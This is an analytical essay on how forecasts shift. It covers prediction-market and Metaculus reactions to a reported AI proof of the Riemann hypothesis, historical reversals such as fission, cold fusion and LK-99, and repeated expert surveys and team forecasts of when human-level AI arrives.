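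Some philosophers deny that Alpöge's result is a triumph. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof has to give people understanding they can share. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. The objection is about what mathematics is for. Most forecasts were about when somebody would prove the hypothesis, and Alpöge's result is a proof in the ordinary sense of the word.

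### How much of the jump was real

In July, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and before the announcement they had moved the date to 2035. These dates and the one from late 2025 may come from different question pages, so they are only roughly comparable. Two Manifold figures supplement the comparison, one from the question *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* and the other from Coinrithm, a site that collects market prices.

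| Date of forecast | Site | Forecast for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manifold, 20 traders | 86% that there will be no accepted proof by 2028 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 forecasters | December 2059 |
| June 2026 | Manifold, 85 traders | 42% that AI will settle it before 2035 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 |

On the Metaculus figures alone, the expected date moved 24 years earlier in twelve months, and then another nine years earlier in a day. The first figure probably greatly overstates how much opinion changed in those twelve months, because a Metaculus forecast stays in place until the forecaster changes it, and few people return often to a question that might take thirty years to settle.

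Suppose 21 people have answered a forecasting question. Thirteen answered 2060 two years ago and haven't visited since, while eight have kept up with the news and say 2032. The median is the eleventh answer, which is 2060. If three of the thirteen log in and change their answers to 2032, the median drops by 28 years. Anyone watching the graph would look for a trigger in that week's news, though earlier news may have changed those three people's minds long before they logged in.

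Forecasts show signs of this neglect. One Metaculus question asked when an AI working independently would settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2025, the median from 20 forecasters was June 2035. By June 2026, after the test with the ten lemmas and the Erdős result, the median from 17 forecasters was December 2035, still nine and a half years away (Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024)). That same month, the price on Manifold implied an even chance of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis by about 2037, assuming the same chance each year. Metaculus forecasters reached a similar date five months later.

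Question wording adds to the gap. The Metaculus question and the Manifold question about 2028 both required publication in a journal, so an AI could prove a theorem years before either question resolved.

To allow for outdated forecasts, Mowshowitz assumes that the true expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, "but not anything like 2026". Newer forecasts support him. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. If they had about three months in mind, that implies a typical wait of about twenty months for the next problem. This is a far faster pace than the Metaculus dates suggested, but the Riemann hypothesis was only one of several problems that could have come next. Tao, who knew both the mathematics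 and the models, had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050. Even allowing for outdated forecasts, the proof came several years earlier than expected.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the wider conclusion that the methods will carry over to improving AI itself. People had named the Riemann hypothesis for three decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so nobody could say that a company had picked an easy problem and called it famous afterwards. This removes the doubt about selection that remained after Navier–Stokes, but it is weaker support for Yudkowsky's claim about improving AI. Williams points out that the ability behind the proof might not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding.

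### P versus NP

The P versus NP problem is whether every puzzle whose answer a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Most theorists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. Within a week of Alpöge's announcement, the price of a real-money contract on somebody settling the question before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50%.

On 23 November, three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, open since the late 1970s, says that a certain formula cannot be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. It does not settle P versus NP, but it is much more closely related to that problem than any result about prime numbers. The price was reported two days later, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise was due to the Riemann proof and how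 much to VP ≠ VNP. Some buyers may also have been reacting to a mistaken fear. On the 23rd, Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described a panic on social media that AI was about to break the encryption that protects banks. That would take a practical proof that P equals NP, the opposite of what theorists expect.

Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, but he thinks the price should have been above 5% beforehand and has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He finds the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. He objects most clearly to traders giving a 16% chance that somebody would settle the problem, with verification, in the remaining 37 days of 2026.

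The arithmetic supports him at both ends. At a steady rate, a 50% chance before 2028 would mean about 6% in the first 37 days and about 73% before 2029. A price of 16% makes sense only if traders suspected that somebody already had a proof. That suspicion was not foolish, since Anthropic had been holding back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis during the previous week, but it would need more support than a precedent.

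The rise from 5% to 50% is harder to call excessive. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19, which is high for two proofs of other theorems. From an earlier price of 20%, a ratio of 4 would have been enough, and two such proofs in four days could plausibly supply that. A sound 5% forecast should reach 50% at most one time in ten, so the 5% was more likely the mistake than the 50%. Mowshowitz, who follows AI forecasts for a living, had not known that the market existed. Traders had probably neglected it, as Metaculus forecasters had neglected theirs, and much of the rise was late correction. The problem was still open on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *K33* (2026).

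## The reversals compared: what triggered them

Nobody will know for some time whether the traders who bet on P versus NP overreacted. Older reversals have had time to hold or collapse, so we can compare what triggered each one with how it turned out. Three more cases from physics help with this comparison. A calculation helped trigger the reversal on nuclear fission. Cold fusion and LK-99, a supposed superconductor, raised hopes that came to nothing, and leaving them out would make every trigger look reliable.

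### Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1945

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". A newspaper report of the speech annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, and soon afterwards he thought of the chain reaction. If one neutron could split a nucleus and release two more, a large enough lump of the right element would give off energy on an industrial scale, or explode, though he knew of no such element. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) names only one other person who had the idea before 1939, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau.

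In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons split uranium. Physicists had been splitting it since 1934 without realising. Within about a week of the news becoming public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that a chain reaction might follow. Fermi called it a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. By late April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had counted the neutrons released when uranium splits and published a figure high enough for a chain reaction.

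A bomb still looked impractical in May 1939, when Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that can sustain the reaction, at 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a jacket that reflects neutrons back. Niels Bohr thought the Americans would have to turn their whole country into a factory to build one. Then in February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out a case that others had neglected, fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits easily. They estimated a critical mass of "something like a pound or two". The estimate had fallen more than ten-thousandfold in nine months, mostly because Frisch and Peierls had calculated a different case.

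Frisch and Peierls's estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed was too low. The British MAUD committee put the amount at 10 kilograms in July 1941, and the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms, though less than half of that would have been enough. The committee also underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than forty. But governments mainly needed to know whether a bomb took kilograms or tons of uranium, and Frisch and Peierls were right that it took kilograms.

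The calculation changed opinion only where people knew about it. It led Britain to set up the MAUD committee. When the committee sent its report to the United States, the head of the American programme, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, had to fly over and tell them. The American programme spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three.

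Germany went wrong because its physicists got a wrong answer when they tested graphite as a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor, and they never found the mistake. British physicists made the same error, but the Americans told them about it.

### Two false alarms

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water between metal electrodes, one of them palladium, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Fusion on that scale should have given off enough neutrons to kill anyone standing nearby. Several laboratories nevertheless announced confirmations within weeks. One of them, at Georgia Tech, withdrew its claim days later, after finding that its neutron detector responded to heat. By early May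 most physicists had rejected cold fusion, and in November a panel of the US energy department found the evidence unconvincing. Public forecasting sites did not exist then, so headlines and withdrawals are the only record of how far opinion moved.

The LK-99 case is much better documented. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but the known ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure. In July 2023 a South Korean team posted papers claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary temperature and pressure.

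The Intrinsic Perspective's *LK-99 as a cautionary tale for prediction markets* compares the odds on Manifold, a play-money site, with posts on Twitter. On 25 July a post by Alex Kaplan, who ran a coffee company and had a physics degree, drew millions of views, and a new Manifold market briefly touched almost 90%. At 10:52 p.m. on 31 July Kaplan posted about a paper of theoretical calculations, and by 11 p.m. the price had reached 66%. According to Wccftech's *The quest for ideal superconductor*, the calculations had found electrons in LK-99 in a pattern common in superconductors. Many materials that do not superconduct have the same pattern.

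The market price poorly reflected what physicists thought. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) reports that the best physicists its writer knew were very sceptical throughout, and that the largest bets against LK-99 came from people with strong forecasting records. A Manifold employee, replying to The Intrinsic Perspective, agreed that newcomers from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders for about a week.

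| Date | Site | Chance that LK-99 is a superconductor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Manifold | almost 90%, briefly | The Intrinsic Perspective |
| 31 July 2023 | Manifold | 66% | The Intrinsic Perspective |
| After 31 July 2023 | Polymarket | 26% | Wccftech |
| 28 August 2023 | several markets | 5 to 10% | Astral Codex Ten |

Astral Codex Ten puts Manifold's high in the 40s, but the employee remembered a peak well below 40%. They may have been looking at different markets, or ignoring brief spikes.

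On 31 July, prices on two large prediction markets were within one percentage point of each other, and Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* took this as a sign that the markets were working. Four weeks later the same writer called them dumb. The agreement was weak evidence, because traders on both sites had been reading the same posts.

Metaculus forecasters were calmer, partly because their questions were stricter. They gave a 10% chance of yes on *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023), and their forecast for a peer-reviewed confirmation before 2025 ended at 0.1%.

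Less than a month after the papers appeared, other laboratories had made pure LK-99 and found that it was an insulator (TechCrunch, *It's official*). The Korean team's samples contained copper sulphide, which changes its crystal structure near the temperature where the team had seen the resistance drop (ScienceAlert). Manifold settled its main LK-99 market as "no" in January 2025.

Markets still react this way to alarming news. In May 2026, after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, traders on Polymarket gave a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year. By 1 June, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the price had fallen to 5%.

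### Eleven reversals and their triggers

| Case | Old expectation | New expectation | Time taken | Trigger | Precursor signals | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1933–41 | "Moonshine" | A bomb needing kilograms of uranium | 8 years, mostly after 1938 | Hahn's discovery, then a calculation | Fermi's experiments of 1934 | Yes |
| Translation, 1954 | No agreed date | 3 to 5 years | Days | IBM's demonstration | None | No |
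| Fusion, ZETA, 1958 | Neutrons of unknown origin | 90% sure they came from fusion | One press conference | Harwell's announcement | None | No |
| Translation, 1959–66 | 3 to 5 years | No predictable prospect | About 6 years | A missed date, then an official review | Bar-Hillel's objections | For decades |
| Fusion, T-3, 1968–69 | Soviet temperature doubted | Temperature accepted | 1 year | A British measurement | Artsimovich's results of 1965 | Yes |
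| Cold fusion, 1989 | Fusion needs great heat | Fusion in a jar | Days | A press conference | None | No |
| Go, 2014–16 | About 2024 | Already achieved | 2 years | Matches against professionals | Two papers of December 2014 | Yes |
| Translation, 2015–17 | Phrase-based systems stay ahead | Neural systems win | 2 years | A blind contest | Papers of 2014 | Yes |
| Self-driving, from 2018 | Robotaxis by 2017 to 2022 | Large scale around 2030 | Several years | Missed dates | Urmson's warning and RAND's mileage figures, 2016 | So far |
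| LK-99, 2023 | Very unlikely | Up to 66% | About a week | Papers and viral posts | None | No |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 2035 | Proved | 1 day | A computer-checked proof | The quasi-Riemann proof | Yes |

The Go match against Lee Sedol left little to interpret, because winning was itself the milestone. Lee chose half the moves, so DeepMind couldn't tailor the test to its program, whereas IBM had tailored its sentences in 1954. The organisers of the blind translation contest of 2016 picked the texts, so the entrants couldn't tailor that test either.

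When a rival British team repeated the Soviet measurement on T-3, the result persuaded people because the team used a different instrument and had good reason to doubt the Soviet figure. The early confirmations of cold fusion were much weaker evidence. They came in a rush from laboratories that hoped to find the effect, some of which had faulty equipment.

Missed dates can only push expectations later, and they can mislead, as the National Ignition Facility's missed 2012 date misled many physicists. Accidents are the least certain trigger, because the only candidate, the crash in Tempe, may not have caused the retractions that followed it.

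Official reviews usually confirmed a change that had already happened. ALPAC reported after sponsors had been losing confidence for years, and the energy department's panel reported six months after most physicists had given up on cold fusion. The MAUD report was the exception, because it helped to start the American bomb programme, although it went unread at first.

Calculations triggered both justified and mistaken reversals. Frisch and Peierls's calculation led to a bomb, and another calculation set off the last spike in the LK-99 market. A calculation depends on its assumptions, and traders who could not judge them were relying on other people's excitement. The Riemann proof is different because a computer can check every step.

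### How people choose famous cases

Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky have used famous failed predictions to argue that experts' confident denials deserve little trust. Michael Aird, a researcher on existential risk, re-examined four of their cases and found them less clear-cut than they appear.

- **Rutherford:** Ord's book on existential risk has Szilard thinking of the chain reaction the morning after the "moonshine" speech. That makes the speech sound absurdly ill-timed, but the speech itself provoked Szilard, and the idea may have come some days later. Rutherford may also have been hiding his real opinion. He once warned a minister that nuclear energy might have a decisive effect on war.
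- **Fermi:** Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so his estimate may have been sound.
- **The atomic bomb:** Yudkowsky points out that Hiroshima surprised almost everyone. Aird replies that the wartime projects were secret, and that several governments knew about them. Surprise at a secret project tells us less about a field that publishes its results.
- **The Wright brothers:** Wilbur Wright is supposed to have said in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away, two years before he flew. The evidence is his own recollection, in 1908, of a remark to his brother.

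Some readers of Aird's critique defended the original argument. One argued that most people who hear "remote possibility" imagine much less than 10%, so Fermi misled his listeners even if his number was sound. Another doubted that the average twentieth-century expert prediction would hold up any better under such close scrutiny.

Aird's stronger point is that the cases were chosen because the experts were wrong. Suppose experts have made a thousand confident denials. If 1% were wrong, there are ten failures to choose from, and if half were wrong, there are five hundred. Either way, a writer who wants four examples will find them, so finding them is no evidence about how often experts are wrong. Four denials drawn at random would be much more informative, because all four would be wrong about once in 100 million draws if experts err 1% of the time, and once in 16 if they err half the time.

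Hand-picked cases can still set a minimum for how often major technologies surprise nearly everyone. If history contains about a hundred technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and both of those surprised nearly everyone, the rate is at least about 2%.

The cases in the table have the same defect, since each was included because opinion moved or a claim caused a stir. They can't show how often a contest or a repeated measurement leaves opinion unchanged. The column of precursor signals is even more suspect, because historians find precursors by starting from a success and looking backwards, and few people remember promising results that led nowhere. The van that crossed the United States in 1995 looked like a precursor, but driverless service was still decades away.

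A better sample would include technologies regardless of whether they had surprised anyone. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports such a search by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress. The group examined 37 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, for single events that clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten such events, and 32% of the trends contained at least one.

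That share is too high for technology in general. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and AI Impacts (2015) calls the resulting frequency a "loose upper bound". Famous inventions often produced no jump. The death rate from syphilis had been falling fast before penicillin, and computer chess improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

Some jumps come from how people define the record. Aircraft improved steadily after 1903 but could not cross the Atlantic until 1919, so their first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best ships'. Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

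A technology and expert opinion about it can also jump at different times. Physicists had understood their theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (roughly −243 °C). In 1986 researchers at IBM found a ceramic that worked slightly above that limit, which was shocking given the theory, though the temperature was close to the existing trend. The huge jump in temperature, to more than 90 kelvin, came a year later, when another team changed the ceramic's composition. The 2023 claim about LK-99 therefore had a respectable precedent, but rival teams could not reproduce it, whereas a rival team had improved on IBM's result.

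Grace's list of ten events would be a fairer test of expert surprise than the usual anecdotes, but someone would have to find out what experts had expected before each one.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, drew four patterns from the same body of research:

1. The first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use.
2. Improvement is often fast after that.
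3. Lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one.
4. Experts disagree about which methods will work until somebody succeeds.

Machine translation fits the first pattern, since the only neural entry in 2015 lost to older systems. AlphaGo does not fit it, and Korzekwa notes that the atomic bomb does not either. Both had sponsors who could develop them without first showing a weak version in public. The fourth pattern fits best. Spitzer was still unconvinced by Soviet tokamaks three years before T-3, and good Go programmers expected Lee Sedol to win. Disagreement among experts is therefore poor evidence that a breakthrough is far away.

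Korzekwa acknowledges that most of his examples began as suggestions for the search for jumps, and he estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong.

### Who checked the claim, and when

Nine of the eleven reversals raised expectations, and five of those nine lasted. In those five, someone other than the claimant had tested the claim, or anyone could see the result, before most of the field changed its mind. In the other four, expectations rose in response to the claimants' own announcements. If outside checks were unrelated to which revisions lasted, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 126 times.

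That figure makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The nine cases are not a random sample, and anyone who sorts them already knows how they turned out. Fission could go in either group, because physicists were working out the consequences of Hahn's discovery within a week, when many had not yet repeated his experiment. Moving that case changes the odds from one in 126 to about one in 25. The comparison is also partly circular. A false alarm is a claim that later evidence undermines, so asking whether a claim passed an outside check comes close to asking whether it was a false alarm.

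The loss from waiting for a check is easier to judge. Checks took a day for the Riemann proof, less than a month for LK-99, under four months for ZETA and about a year for T-3. A forecaster who waited for these checks would have avoided the false alarms about ZETA and LK-99 and lost a year at most on the genuine results. The British government could not safely wait for a check in 1940, because nobody could test Frisch and Peierls's estimate against a real bomb until 1945.

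## Repeated surveys and running forecasts of human-level AI

Researchers can check whether forecasters have changed their minds about human-level AI, but until such a machine exists, nobody can check the forecasts themselves as the British team checked the Soviet plasma temperature. AI Impacts has the longest record of how these forecasts have changed. It surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical main questions each time.

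In 2023 AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues, and it paid people to take part. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI's dangers had no special reason to reply.

| Survey | People who took part | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
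|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

### Every task and every occupation

The two columns of dates should be close together. The HLMI question covers every task, the question on "full automation of labour" covers every occupation, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both definitions are about what is feasible, and both ignore work such as jury service, where it matters that a human does it.

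Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they point out that the two questions were introduced differently. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents forecast when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a late date for the automation of all occupations.

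The form of the question also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts gave half the researchers fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years until each, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probability at each. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the thirteen-year revision between 2022 and 2023, but it cannot easily explain the revision. AI Impacts used both forms in both years, and even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

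Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date at which the forecast chance reaches 50% moved 48 years earlier for occupations and 13 years earlier for HLMI. The larger shift does not mean that researchers changed their minds more about occupations, because the curve for occupations is flatter. In the 2023 survey, the chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year, while the chance for occupations rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. If researchers add the same number of percentage points to both curves, the date for occupations moves about four times as far as the date for HLMI, which is close to the observed ratio of 3.7.

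The occupations date had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. More than half of the 48-year fall in the occupations date from 2022 to 2023 therefore only reversed the previous rise. From 2016 to 2023, the occupations date moved 20 years earlier and the HLMI date moved 14 years earlier.

### Did ChatGPT cause the shift?

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the 2023 survey opened on 5 October 2023. The timing suggests that ChatGPT brought forward the expected date of human-level AI. The shift is probably real. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large among people who answered in the fixed-probability form would arise by chance in about one in ten thousand surveys.

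The cause is harder to establish. The fourteen months between the surveys also included two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI and the first serious moves by governments to regulate it. Because one survey came before all these events and the other after, they can't show whether the chatbot or the letters changed researchers' views. They also can't show whether opinion jumped in December 2022 or changed gradually over the year.

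Different people also answered each survey. Widening the survey from two venues to six made little difference, but other changes in the respondents could have moved the median forecast. In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than those who took it in North America. If the share of respondents with first degrees from Asia rose between 2022 and 2023, the median would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. Only 73% of those who started the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, so the 2022 answers may over-represent patient people.

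Answers about nearer milestones moved much less. The two surveys had 32 tasks in common, including folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and coding a payment site. Their expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Part of the reason is that a task researchers expected in 2030 could only move a few years earlier. But if researchers had decided because of ChatGPT that all of AI was further along than expected, they should not have given later dates for a third of the tasks. They may have changed their minds more about where the field was heading than about what it would do next.

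More than a thousand researchers took part in AI Impacts' fourth survey in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

### A panel of the same people

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the problem of changing respondents. Murphy and colleagues designed it as a monthly survey of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its first wave, in summer 2025, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of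 the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels, and their rating is the average level weighted by those probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
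| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point of their first rating, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. The average change was small partly because some large individual changes cancelled out. One point is a big difference on this scale, roughly that between electricity and agriculture, so a panellist could change her view considerably and still be among the 74%. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

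In the nine months between the two waves, AI systems overtook several of the panel's forecasts, but most panellists revised their estimates of AI's impact by a fraction of a point. This is not directly comparable with the thirteen-year shift in the AI Impacts surveys, because the panel estimated impact by a fixed year and the AI Impacts surveys estimated a date. Still, it weakens the idea that experts' views of AI change abruptly whenever the technology does.

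The panel has given dates for artificial general intelligence only once, because the impact question was the first that the institute repeated. The median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The milestone excludes physical work and a tenth of desk work, and allows the software to cost up to five times as much as human labour. It is therefore easier than HLMI, but the panel's date is later than AI researchers' 2023 date. Changing the respondents and wording can evidently affect forecasts more than two and a half years of progress.

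The same wave included forecasts that people could check quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon when the wave opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

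The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, while going from there to eight hours in mid-2030 means doubling about every three years. Some experts may have had a specific reason to expect such a slowdown, but anyone could produce these numbers without one by extending the recent trend for the near question and relying on a general feeling about the 2030s for the distant one.

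### A question that meant two things

In November 2025 readers of the panel's first report found a more serious fault. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cancer cures. But the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

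Two panellists can forecast the same share of votes for "rapid" progress but disagree about how likely it is to be the majority verdict, so the share is not that probability. A panellist who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" would answer 23, and so would one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. The first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning a majority, while the second thinks it has a 23% chance.

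The institute corrected the wording in the report and the launch post but did not accept every complaint. Critics also objected that even the slowest scenario required household robots and AI that could do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, which left sceptics with no scenario to choose. A team member replied that "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought that scenario had already arrived. People who disagree that much about the present will give different forecasts even where they expect the same progress, and they will seem to change their minds whenever they reinterpret the scenario.

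Later waves have not updated the AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers wave nine, on catastrophes and cybercrime. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers wave ten, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and concerned benefits, still using slow and rapid scenarios. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

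### Metaculus

According to Grace and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The expected date moved eight years earlier in about two years, a ratio of 4, which counts as abrupt. Two readings that far apart can't show whether the median fell in one drop after a model release or in dozens of small steps. Even a sharp drop in a particular week would need careful interpretation, because the Metaculus median can fall when a few people return to a question they answered long ago, as the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis showed.

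Other forecasts from the early 2020s were scattered far more widely. The forecasting group Samotsvety had a median of 2043, and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had a median of 2040. One formal model, which compares the computing needed to train AI with the computing done by biological brains, gave 2052. Another, which treats progress as a series of necessary insights, gave a date after 3000. These forecasts do not all concern the same milestone, but a forecaster who switched models could change her date by centuries without any news about AI.

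### One team's dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its forecasts and the reasons for them several times a year, so readers can follow its revisions. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI.

The group's main milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when the company would rather lay off its human researchers too.

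| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | not stated |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

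**December 2025.** The dates came with a new model that extrapolated METR's time horizons. Late 2029 was a smaller change than it seemed to people who knew the group for its scenario *AI 2027*. When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were already somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. The median can be later than the most likely year because much of the probability is spread over many later years.

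Some of the retreat was real. Lifland's previous median for a slightly harder milestone had been 2030, so his date moved at least a year or two later. The group's old model had given December 2028 for that milestone, and Lifland had added time for mistakes he could not identify. In August he wrote that his own date now looked more accurate than the model's (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

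**April 2026.** Both medians moved about a year and a half earlier in roughly three months, or about six months for each month that passed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to time horizons, which grew faster in a new version of METR's test, and three new models had kept up the pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

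A three-year task is about 6,000 working hours, or twelve doublings from a horizon of 1.5 hours, which take about 66 months at 5.5 months each. Shortening the doubling time to four months cuts the wait to 48 months, and requiring only a one-year task cuts it to about 42. The shorter doubling time, which came from a measured trend, accounts for three quarters of the reduction. The rest comes from the lower task requirement, which was based on Kokotajlo's impression of one AI model. These waits are longer than his published dates imply because his forecasting model includes AI speeding up its own development.

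Two months before the April update, the group published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace an automated coder would still arrive in 2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's median of late 2029, so the result was evidence both that the scenario was too fast and that his own forecast was too slow.

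In August 2026 the group's forecast dates barely moved, although it had changed its method again. Its members were unsure what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now gave most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

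The calculation's result depends on its starting figure, and estimates of that figure ranged widely. An experiment by METR had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4 in a survey. The calculation gives the spring of 2029 if it starts from 1.2 and the autumn of 2027 if it starts from 4.

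Kokotajlo found it striking that extrapolating from time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave nearly the same date. However, one person had chosen the inputs to all three methods, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views. The group also clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which it had previously left vague. Some of the change in its dates since April may therefore come from defining the question differently.

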